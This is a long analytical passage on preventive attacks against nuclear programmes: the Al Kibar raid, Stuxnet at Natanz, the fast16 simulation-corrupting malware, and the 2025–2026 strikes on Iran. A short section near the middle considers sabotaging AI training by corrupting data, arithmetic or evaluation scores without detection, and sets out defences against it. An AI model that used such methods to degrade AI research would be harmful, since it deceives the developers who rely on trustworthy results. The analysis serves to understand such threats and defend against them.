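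Syria finished the pump house and the pipeline to the river in early August 2007. The officials expected weeks or months of testing after that, but no construction remained that a satellite could see, so they had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any time. In 1981 Israel had treated the start-up of Osirak as the deadline for attacking it, and by that reasoning even a few weeks of diplomacy would have looked dangerous. Assad would have learned from a public demand that the reactor had been discovered, and he would still have had time to load the fuel.

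Syria later put off inspectors for years, which gives this objection some support, but by then it had buried the evidence. Stalling would have been harder if the reactor had still been standing and the photographs had been presented at the UN. Nobody knows whether Bush's plan would have worked, because Israel bombed the reactor before he could try it.

Israel and the United States shared intelligence about the same state-run reactor, but Israel bombed it while the United States declined to. State ownership therefore cannot explain why they acted differently. Israel was Syria's neighbour, had fought several wars against it, and was the most likely target of a Syrian bomb, so it was willing to act on weaker evidence about what the plutonium was for.

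### The silence after the raid

Israel had announced the Osirak raid the day after it happened, but this time both Israel and the United States kept quiet. The Bush administration briefed 22 members of Congress in September and October 2007 but disclosed nothing more widely until the following April. A US official then explained that if the two governments had confirmed the raid and the reactor, Syria would have felt "great pressure to retaliate", which could have led to a wider war. Bush's memoir attributes the same concern to Olmert, who did not want to back Assad into a corner.

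The theory is that a leader whose enemy boasts about an attack has to hit back or look weak to his own army and public. If the attacker says nothing, the leader can play the attack down. This works only if the victim wants to keep quiet too, and Syria did. Its workers removed equipment at night or under tarpaulins, blew up what remained of the building on 10 October, and covered the site with earth. That month Assad told the BBC that Israel had bombed an unused military building.

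Syria did not retaliate, but Israel's silence about the strike may have had little to do with that. Newspapers reported within weeks that the target had been a nuclear site. Syria had also not retaliated in October 2003, when Israel openly bombed a militant training camp near Damascus. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate for the Osirak raid either. Syria's forces were much weaker than Israel's, which alone could explain its restraint. Israel lost very little by keeping quiet, so silence was a sensible precaution even if it made no difference.

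Israel did not acknowledge the raid until March 2018 (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). By then Assad had been fighting a civil war for seven years and was in no position to start another war over the 2007 raid.

### The IAEA's finding of 2011

IAEA inspectors visited the site in June 2008. Syria told them the destroyed building was a military one connected with missiles, and that the area had too little electricity for a reactor. The inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the river pumps running. The pumps had enough capacity to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said they supplied a water treatment plant about 5 km away, but it had connected them to that plant only after the raid.

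The inspectors also found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from the missiles Israel had used, which the IAEA considered unlikely. Syria's Atomic Energy Commission had also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that improves concrete's ability to block radiation. The barite was supposedly for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The commission stopped the remaining deliveries after the raid.

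In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. The agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. The board did not close the case until 9 September 2026, according to Murphy (2026), *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*.

In its 2011 report, the IAEA expressed regret that nobody had given it the information in time and that force was used before it could establish the facts. This was milder than the Security Council's response to the Osirak raid.

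The raid also seems to have worked better than the one on Osirak. Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme, whereas there is no public evidence that Syria tried to replace its reactor. Syria kept the uranium, which inspectors did not see until 2026, but had no reactor that could use it. The raid may have worked better partly because Syria depended on a foreign supplier and had a single reactor. The civil war that began in 2011 would also have made rebuilding harder, so the outcome was not due to the raid alone.

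### Secrecy, military purpose and state ownership

Syria's secrecy about the reactor probably made the aftermath easier for Israel. Iraq could protest the loss of a declared and inspected reactor, but Syria could not protest the loss of its own without admitting that it had broken its agreement with the IAEA. Syria could still complain that Israel had attacked its territory and bombed a military building. But if Assad had pressed that complaint, other countries would have asked to see the ruins.

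It is less clear that this helped bring about the attack. Israel had survived the condemnation over Osirak without much harm, so avoiding a second round had only modest value. Olmert also could not be certain Assad would keep quiet.

Secrecy had a stronger effect on how outsiders judged the reactor's purpose. With little direct evidence of a weapons programme, the Americans treated concealment as a reason to suspect one. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said that the reactor was "not intended for peaceful purposes" and went straight on to how carefully Syria had hidden it. If Syria had declared the reactor and let inspectors count the fuel rods, Bush's diplomatic option would have been easier to defend. But hiding the reactor had protected it for about six years, because nobody could bomb a reactor they had not identified. Formal theory on hidden programmes deals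 with this trade-off.

Which feature of Al Kibar provoked the attack cannot be determined from this case, because the project was state-run, secret, undeclared and apparently military. Comparisons with other reactors help only a little. Israel bombed Osirak even though Iraq had declared it, so a reactor does not have to be secret to be attacked. Israel did not attack the Syrian state's small, declared research reactor, so state ownership was not enough to bring an attack. This is weak evidence about the role of ownership, however, because that reactor was far too small to make plutonium for a bomb, and Israel would have had no reason to attack it whoever owned it.

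If a private Syrian company had built the same reactor in the same canyon with the same North Korean help, Israel would have expected Assad to take the plutonium and would have had the same reason to attack. But the company would have found it harder to keep the secret. Syria refused to give IAEA inspectors more information on the grounds that the site was military. The IAEA replied that military sites were not exempt, but Syria still kept the inspectors from returning for years.

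## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Natanz

Israel could end Syria's plutonium project in one night because the project depended on a single reactor. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz held thousands of centrifuges in underground halls, and Iran could make more. Starting in about 2007, attackers damaged the plant with Stuxnet, malware that took over the industrial controllers running the centrifuges. The malware remained secret until 2010.

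Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) is the fullest account of how Stuxnet was meant to work. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, compared the code with photographs and film Iran had released of its control room.

### A plant that expected breakages

Natanz used a centrifuge called the IR-1, based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never got it to run reliably. Langner estimates that it enriched uranium at half its theoretical rate at best, and that Iran made up for this by building IR-1s faster than they broke. Officials close to the IAEA put normal breakage at up to 10 per cent a year, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

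Each cascade linked 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, a protection system shut the valves around it so technicians could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. If too many centrifuges in one stage shut down, the gas pressure in that stage rose. Iran therefore added an exhaust valve to each stage to release the excess.

Control-room screens showed each isolated centrifuge as a grey dot. These dots were so ordinary that they appeared in official press photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit. A saboteur could therefore break a moderate number of extra centrifuges without arousing much suspicion.

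### The attack on the valves

The American security company Symantec calls the oldest known version Stuxnet 0.5. It was in development by November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. This version attacked the protection system by infecting the Siemens controllers that operated the valves, then waiting for a specific combination of conditions in the plant. Each controller could serve up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

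Once those conditions occurred, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms, so the plant appeared to be running normally. Meanwhile, it shut the valves on the first two and last two stages of each cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, and the pressure rose. The exhaust valves should have opened, but Langner thinks the malware had recalibrated the pressure sensors so that high pressure registered as normal.

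Symantec took some of the valves for shut-offs between stages, whereas The Langner Group identified the first fifteen as relief valves for excess pressure. On either reading, the attack put extra stress on the centrifuges and hid it from the staff.

The malware monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped the attack before the rising pressure turned the gas solid. Letting the gas solidify would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would probably have found the cause quickly. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear out the rotors so that they failed early. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research organisation headed by the physicist David Albright, supports this reading in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The paper notes that the attack affected only six of the 18 cascades in a module (a block of cascades),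 enough to damage many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

### The attack on the rotors

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. The new version infected the smaller controllers that set the centrifuges' speed. It raised that speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and then returned them to full speed, which took 50 minutes. As an IR-1 speeds up or slows down, it passes through speeds at which the rotor vibrates strongly and may break.

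Albright, Brannan and Walrond calculated that the top speed in the code was close to the mechanical limit of the aluminium rotors. They doubted that the rotors would reach that speed, because at the code's rate of acceleration the rotors would still be somewhat short of it after 15 minutes. The rotors might not have slowed much during the slowdown either. Even so, vibration might have broken them at a speed below the limit.

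This version suspended the plant's control program, so any screen showing rotor speeds would have kept displaying the last values from before the attack. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so a frozen reading looked right. The malware also turned off warnings from the frequency converters, the devices that set the speed of each motor. Langner points out that staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection. Many accounts of Stuxnet say this version used the 21-second recording, but it did not.

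### The contractors and the spread

The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet. Engineers program such systems from ordinary Windows laptops, which may belong to an outside firm, so an infected laptop or USB stick could carry malware into the plant. The first version of Stuxnet spread only through project files for Siemens's engineering software, and someone had to bring an infected file or computer to Natanz. The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks, even from computers without that software.

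Langner gives two possible reasons for the change. The attackers may have lost access to the plant's authorised staff, or outside firms they could not reach directly may have set up the drive system.

Stuxnet logged the computers it infected, and Symantec used the logs to trace its route. The attackers targeted five industrial organisations in Iran in three waves over ten months, according to a press report that ohomen171 (2011) reposted in *Symantec Report Says That Stuxnet Malware Aimed At Five Iranian Facilities*. The Russian security company Kaspersky later identified the five as Iranian companies, most of which worked in industrial automation. At least one had close links to the centrifuge programme, so it may be inaccurate to call all five private.

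The attackers seem to have chosen these companies only because their staff or equipment might provide a way into Natanz, just as the French works in La Seyne had been a target only because it held Iraq's reactor cores. Private ownership did not protect the companies, and it may have made them easier to infect than the guarded plant they served.

Albright and his co-authors mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had already sabotaged Turkish frequency converters used at Natanz's pilot plant.

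Stuxnet's ability to spread also led to its discovery. The 2009 version exploited Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft and carried stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate software, which made it look far more suspicious than the first version. It escaped to computers outside Natanz and crashed some of them. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security company, found it. Analysts then found the dormant valve attack in the same code.

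Factories elsewhere largely escaped physical damage, because the speed attack began only if the malware found enough frequency converters of two particular makes. Langner suspects that by 2009 the attackers no longer cared much about staying hidden. They may also have hoped that a self-copying worm would lead them to secret Iranian sites.

### About 1,000 centrifuges

Albright, Brannan and Walrond estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 the plant held at its peak in November 2009. At the normal breakage rate of up to 10 per cent a year, Iran would have expected to lose no more than about 220 in three months.

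Most of the visible trouble was in one module, A26, which had 18 cascades. The IAEA's reports show the decline:

| Date of IAEA data | Cascades enriching in A26 | Cascades not enriching in A26 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 12, including 11 disconnected |

The 11 disconnected cascades contained 1,804 centrifuges, but Iran may have disconnected many that still worked.

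Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, even though Iran was taking A26 apart and had fewer working cascades, and it stayed higher afterwards. The broken centrifuges probably came largely from cascades that had already stopped enriching. Six cascades in A26 kept enriching, as did all but one in the older module, A24. Operators may also have replaced broken centrifuges in the productive cascades first, which would have hidden some of the damage there.

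The evidence that Stuxnet caused the breakages is good but circumstantial. The code listed a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, the figure that an official from a government monitoring Iran had given the Institute for the IR-1 centrifuge in 2008. Ahmadinejad and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, both had reason to play down the damage. Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that enemy software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", while Salehi said that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm.

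Faulty parts could also have caused the failures. Albright and his co-authors thought this less likely, since it would not explain why the centrifuges in A26 ran for months before they failed. Van Dine (2017) treats Stuxnet as the established cause. Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner, who is more careful, accepts that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause.

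### How much time Iran lost

The public data do not support a delay as long as American officials claimed. The officials said Stuxnet set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in the student journal Inquiries. In early 2011 the Institute concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium, the Iran Times reported. Joby Warrick of the Washington Post found that Iran had quickly replaced the lost centrifuges despite international sanctions, according to a summary of his report by Daily Alert.

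In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of damage from Stuxnet "circumstantial and inconclusive" and judges the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks Stuxnet caused at best a temporary slowdown in enrichment. Cato adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

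Iran's stock of enriched uranium might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth does not prove that Iran lost no time. Barzashka accepts this in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, but maintains that there was no setback. Production was also well below what the IR-1 centrifuges were designed to achieve, but this is weak evidence of sabotage because they had always performed poorly.

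The best argument for a larger effect is that Iran may have been short of materials to build more centrifuges. In 2011 the Institute thought that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. With about 9,000 installed, 1,000 lost to ordinary wear and another 1,000 to Stuxnet, Iran would have had enough left for 1,000 to 4,000 more, so the loss to Stuxnet could have mattered a great deal. But Iran kept adding working centrifuges until it agreed to an interim freeze in November 2013, so a shortage did not stop it before then.

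A further interruption may have occurred in late 2010, when the IAEA recorded an unexplained halt to enrichment at Natanz (Albright, Stricker and Walrond 2010, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*). The evidence fits a delay of some months to the plant's expansion. For the delay to have been two years, Iran would have to have been on course to expand the plant much faster than it ever had.

Barzashka goes further and argues that Stuxnet helped Iran, if Iran wanted a bomb, because it made Iranian engineers more careful about security and led foreign governments to relax, believing the programme had suffered badly. The improvement in security was limited, since saboteurs damaged Natanz again in 2020 and 2021. It is hard to judge how far governments relaxed, but a government that overestimated the delay would have had less reason to look for other ways to stop Iran.

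After Stuxnet was discovered, Iranian engineers could suspect sabotage whenever equipment failed, as the journalist Kim Zetter describes in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026). Production figures would not reflect this harm, which is of a kind that Rovner and his colleagues expect from sabotage.

### Who made it

Almost every outside analyst attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Zetter states as fact that the two countries made it. She reports that American officials tested the sabotage in early 2006 and showed the results to President George W. Bush, who approved the operation. She also reports that a Dutch agent installed the malware in Iran in autumn 2007.

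The technical evidence points to a state but does not identify which one. The developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, including the types of frequency converter, which even the IAEA did not know. Langner writes that work on the 2009 version had "a new center of gravity in Maryland", plainly hinting at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which is based there. The case for joint American and Israeli responsibility therefore depends mainly on journalists' sources, supported by the code and by both countries' obvious motives. It is strong enough to use here, and much stronger than the case against Israel for the explosion at La Seyne.

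### fast16 and the false simulations

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, analysed an older piece of sabotage malware in *fast16* (2026), published that April. The malware, also called fast16, changed the results of engineering calculations and did not damage machinery. Timestamps show that its developers built the main components in July and August 2005. Stuxnet was already in development by that November, so, as Zetter points out, fast16 was more a parallel effort than a forerunner.

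The malware installed itself deep in Windows, where it could intercept programs as the computer read them from disk. It used 101 rules to look for particular sequences of instructions, and when it found a match it altered the program in memory. One change inserted code that rescaled the numbers in a calculation. The engineer's program still ran, but some of its results were wrong.

SentinelLABS could not say for certain which programs the attackers had targeted. In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. The malware altered results only when the program was simulating high explosives and the material's density exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and reaches 30 only under the kind of shock that sets off an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a uranium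 core until a chain reaction starts.

Above that density, one version of the attack reduced the simulated pressure by a growing percentage, which would reach 99 per cent at 60 grams per cubic centimetre. If the reduction grows in a straight line, it would be about 3 per cent at 31 grams per cubic centimetre and 10 per cent at 33. Albright told Zetter that engineers would probably not have noticed a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent.

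Albright believes the false pressures would have persuaded the engineers that a sound design had failed, and that they would have wasted months changing it. Symantec is less sure. In its test, the altered program compressed the simulated uranium more than it should have, presumably because lower pressure made the metal resist less. The engineers might have seen a false failure, a false success or inconsistent figures. Any of these results could have slowed them down, but each would have led to different mistakes.

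The malware copied itself to other machines on the same network, so engineers who reran a suspicious calculation on a second computer there would have got the same wrong answer. Running it on a machine kept separate from the network would have revealed the error. Symantec also found that the attackers had written rules for up to ten builds of the engineers' software, apparently over several years. They added rules for one older build after those for a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had blamed the newer build and gone back to the older one.

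The target was probably Iran. Albright cites the dates, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed, but he does not rule out North Korea or Syria. Iran is known to have used LS-DYNA in explosives research. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent study of the code, calls it plausible that Iran relied on such software for its nuclear work.

However, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its work on nuclear weapons in 2003. If all of it had stopped, fast16 would have had little to corrupt in 2005. Albright believes that computer simulations continued on a smaller scale. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) explains that such work is important for weapon design and easy to hide.

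Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks the malware was probably American. The main evidence is a stolen NSA file that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. The file listed software that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, and its advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the NSA knew of fast16 and considered it friendly, but an ally could have made it. No victim has come forward, and nobody has shown that the malware delayed anything.

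### False results and AI training

Stuxnet worked because software could break the centrifuges' spinning rotors. A data centre has no equally fragile part that software can destroy by the thousand, and its owner can replace a failed chip without losing the model. An AI model is the result of a very long computation, so it resembles the simulations that fast16 attacked more than it resembles the centrifuges. SentinelLABS describes fast16 as an early sign of sabotage against very expensive computing work of national importance.

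A saboteur could make a model worse by corrupting its training data or the arithmetic. Corrupting the scores that researchers use to compare designs might be more effective, because the researchers would then discard good ideas and spend months of computing time on bad ones, much as Albright thinks the bomb designers did. AI research normally produces many failed experiments, so a few more would attract little attention, like the extra grey dots at Natanz.

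Iran's designers could not set off a nuclear bomb to check a simulation, but an AI developer can test the finished model. Testing would expose a large fault, though it would not show how good the model would have been without interference. Training also tolerates small arithmetic errors, and developers deliberately use less precise numbers to save time. An attacker would therefore need errors large or systematic enough to matter but too small to notice.

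Repeating an entire training run on clean computers would cost about as much as the original run. A developer can instead repeat short parts of it on separate machines and compare the results, provided that the attacker has not reached those machines too. Private and government laboratories would both need trustworthy hardware for the comparison, and staff willing to suspect sabotage when a result looks merely disappointing.

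### Sabotage in place of bombing

Zetter thinks both Stuxnet and fast16 were meant to gain time to bring Iran back to negotiations. Stuxnet let the attackers sabotage a plant with far less risk of war than bombing it. By Zetter's account, Bush had already approved the sabotage of Natanz when he refused to bomb Al Kibar in 2007. Iran described Natanz as civilian, and IAEA inspectors visited it. Bush seems to have required much less evidence of a weapons programme for sabotage than for an air strike.

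This is worrying for AI developers, whose work is nearly always dual-use. A rival that lacked the evidence to justify bombing a data centre might still be willing to corrupt the results produced there. Some writers propose sabotaging AI training as a form of deterrence.

As in Syria, secrecy may also have helped contain the conflict, because Iranian officials could describe the damage as slight. Iran did not respond with open military force, even after journalists and security companies blamed the United States and Israel.

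But sabotage left the reason for attacking Natanz in place. Zetter reports in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that an explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant there, and that another explosion and a blackout hit the site in April 2021. These attacks were cruder than Stuxnet and much harder for Iran to mistake for ordinary faults. In 2025 the attackers turned to open bombing.

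## The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 as part of a much wider war. An Iranian opposition group had revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz more than two decades before the 2025 strikes. Until those strikes, Iran's enemies had used sabotage and assassination against the programme but had never openly bombed its enrichment plants.

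### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see the plant the next day, but the bombing started first (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). American and Iranian negotiators were also about to meet for a sixth round of talks.

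Israel's first attacks damaged Natanz, killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists and several military commanders, and hit missile launch sites. Over the next few days Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Arak and several buildings at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into gas for enrichment and could turn it into metal for a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security divided the targets into plants for making weapons-grade material and sites for developing the weapon. The weapon sites included the current and former headquarters of SPND, the defence research body that succeeded Iran's old weapons programme.

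Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies inside a mountain. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, suspects that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was counting on the United States to finish the attack, since he promised to "eliminate" the programme although he lacked the means to do it. Early on 22 June, Iranian time, American aircraft hit Fordow with the largest conventional bomb in the US arsenal, which had never been used in combat. American forces also struck Natanz and fired dozens of cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran, which had been firing missiles at Israel since the first day, then fired some at an American base in Qatar after warning Washington, and a ceasefire followed.

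The evidence suggests that the strikes were preventive rather than pre-emptive. General Dan Caine, America's most senior military officer, said the aim was to "severely degrade Iran's nuclear weapons infrastructure", according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Nuclear Strikes on Iran* (2025). Neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 17 June that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Iran had declared Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan to the IAEA, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that inspectors visited the two enrichment plants often and had reported no uranium missing.

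### The war that began in February 2026

Several more rounds of talks failed before the second attack. *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, by the American research institute CSIS, contrasts the limited American strikes of June 2025 with those of 28 February 2026, which hit Iran's leaders, military bases and missile factories as well as what was left of the nuclear programme. The first of the February strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

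American officials again gave stopping Iran from getting a bomb as a main reason for the strikes. "That is the goal of this operation," Vice-President JD Vance wrote on 2 March. But a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald in May 2026, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, found that American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets and left most nuclear targets to Israel. One reason may be that few nuclear targets remained that could be destroyed easily and safely.

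It was hard to establish what the attackers had hit. Arab News' *No sign Iran's nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says* reports that at the start of the war Grossi said he had no indication of damage to any nuclear installation, and that minutes later Iran's ambassador told reporters Natanz had been attacked. The Jerusalem Post reported that on 3 March the Israeli army announced a strike on Min Zadai, a partly underground complex where it said scientists were developing weapon components. Satellite images later confirmed severe damage to a plant at Khondab that made heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* dates that attack to 27 March, the same day Iran reported an attack on its uranium ore plant at Ardakan.

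### The Darkhovin report and the position in December 2026

The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April and in June signed a memorandum to end the war. President Donald Trump declared the deal over on 8 July, after more than a week of daily strikes by both sides.

On 19 July Iran's Atomic Energy Organization said that American forces had hit the unfinished nuclear power station at Darkhovin, in the south-west, with "a number of projectiles". The IAEA said it was looking into the reports, and that the plant was in the very early stages of construction and had held no nuclear material when inspectors last visited (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Watchdog Calls for Restraint as Iran Says US Attacked Unfinished*, 2026). Iran gave no details of the damage (Dincel, *Iran says US attack targeted nuclear power plant under construction*, 2026). The American account of that night's targets listed command centres,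 air defences, coastal observation posts, launchers and communications networks, but no power station (Babel, *Iran accuses US of attacking unfinished nuclear power plant and threatens retaliation*).

The Americans may have been aiming at something nearby, or Iran may have exaggerated. A deliberate attack would have done almost nothing to delay a bomb, because a building site without a reactor or fuel cannot produce plutonium. Such an attack would make more sense as punishment or economic pressure. The US government described that day's strikes as punishment for the deaths of two American service members in Jordan.

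Iran and the United States were still exchanging fire in November. On 26 November Trump said that if he resumed large-scale strikes he would "absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain", a deeply buried site near Natanz, although he had seen no real activity there (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). He had recently suggested that Iran had until the new year to accept a deal. On 1 December he said he no longer wanted one, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026).

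### Rival estimates of the delay

Trump said in June 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Davenport collected other assessments from the weeks that followed. The two later entries in the table come from the Miami Herald and from *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), which summarises a study by the Institute for Science and International Security.

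| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | June 2025 | Programme set back "maybe a few months" |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | June 2025 | "Years" to rebuild the three main sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Ability to build weapons set back "by many years" |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | 29 June 2025 | Enrichment could resume in a "matter of months" |
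| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | Programme set back one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies (unnamed sources) | Reported May 2026 | Time needed to build a bomb up from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |
| Institute for Science and International Security | May 2026 | Low chance of completing a bomb even in one to two years |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Grossi estimated how long Iran needed to get some centrifuges running, and Gabbard how long it needed to rebuild whole plants. The intelligence agencies estimated how long Iran would need to make a bomb once it tried. Both ends of their range rose by about six months, so on their figures that is how long the strikes of June 2025 delayed a bomb. News reports that mention "up to a year" are giving the total time to a bomb, which is easily mistaken for the delay.

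Even if Gabbard was right about the plants, the strikes may not have set the programme back by years. The Institute said in September 2025 that the June strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three sites (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). But the military analyst Michael Eisenstadt estimates that a small secret plant might need only a few hundred advanced centrifuges. That is one or two per cent of the number lost. In *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), written three months before the first strikes, Eisenstadt expected that Iran could restore a significant enrichment capability within a year or two if it hurried, and sooner if centrifuges and enriched uranium survived.

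Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that the surviving uranium hardly mattered because Israel had destroyed the plant at Isfahan that could turn it into metal. Losing the plant was a real obstacle to building a weapon in June 2025, but it remains one only as long as Iran has no other workshop that can make the metal.

The sharpest disagreement, in May 2026, was over whether the war had changed the time Iran needed to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies thought it had not. The Institute thought this was inconsistent with the visible destruction, because Israel and the United States had destroyed at least six nuclear-related sites, and perhaps as many as twelve, including places where Iran would have designed, tested and assembled a weapon. Satellite images are good evidence that a building is in ruins, but they cannot show whether the equipment was still inside. The intelligence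 estimate, however, reached the public through anonymous sources, who did not explain how the agencies had accounted for the damage to weapon sites. The agencies seem to have thought Iran was limited mainly by its supply of uranium, while the Institute seems to have thought the main limit was the skill and equipment needed to make a working weapon. If the Institute is right about the weapon sites, Iran could have plenty of uranium and still be unable to build a weapon.

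Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of repair or reconstruction at the damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, November 2026). Part of the delay since June 2025 is therefore due to Iran's choice not to rebuild, although the threat of further bombing probably influenced that choice.

### The missing uranium

When the first strikes began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg as a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock is enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Little further enrichment is needed, because at 60 per cent each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with less than 0.7 kg of uranium-238.

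Nobody outside Iran has confirmed where the uranium is. The IAEA believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, and the Institute thinks most of the stock is in tunnels there and near Natanz. General Caine told senators in June 2025 that the United States could not destroy the deepest parts of Isfahan. The American missiles may have been meant only to collapse the tunnel entrances, and Vance said the goal was to "bury" the material.

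Buried uranium can be dug up. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA noted "regular vehicular activity" around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to count the material there as soon as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. The Arms Control Association presumes that inspectors fear Iran is moving uranium to the area around the plant.

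Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and since February 2026 they have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany said the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months and could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any. A day earlier, Iran, Russia and China had said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended.

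Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, suggested that requests for access might be a way of finding out how well American weapons had worked. Iran has obvious reasons to say this, but the concern has some basis. If an inspector establishes that a stock survived, and where it is, any government that reads the report also learns what remains to be bombed.

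### Killing scientists

Israel has long been the chief suspect in the murders of Iranian nuclear scientists. The Ardakan ore plant is named after one victim, Darioush Rezaeinejad, whom gunmen shot in Tehran in 2011. In June 2025 Israel began killing scientists openly and in much larger numbers. The dead included Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, Akbar Motallebizadeh and Said Borji. WHMI, an American radio station, links all three to weapons work. Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, died in the 2026 war.

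David Albright, who runs the Institute, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Knowledge in his sense is what a scientist can write down, such as a design or a formula. Know-how is the skill of someone who has cast uranium metal or timed explosive charges and learned what goes wrong. A successor who has the files may still have to repeat the mistakes. Losing people with this skill could matter particularly in Iran, because American intelligence agencies and the IAEA think it stopped developing warheads in 2003. Few people would have had direct experience of the work, and the youngest would have been in middle age by 2025.

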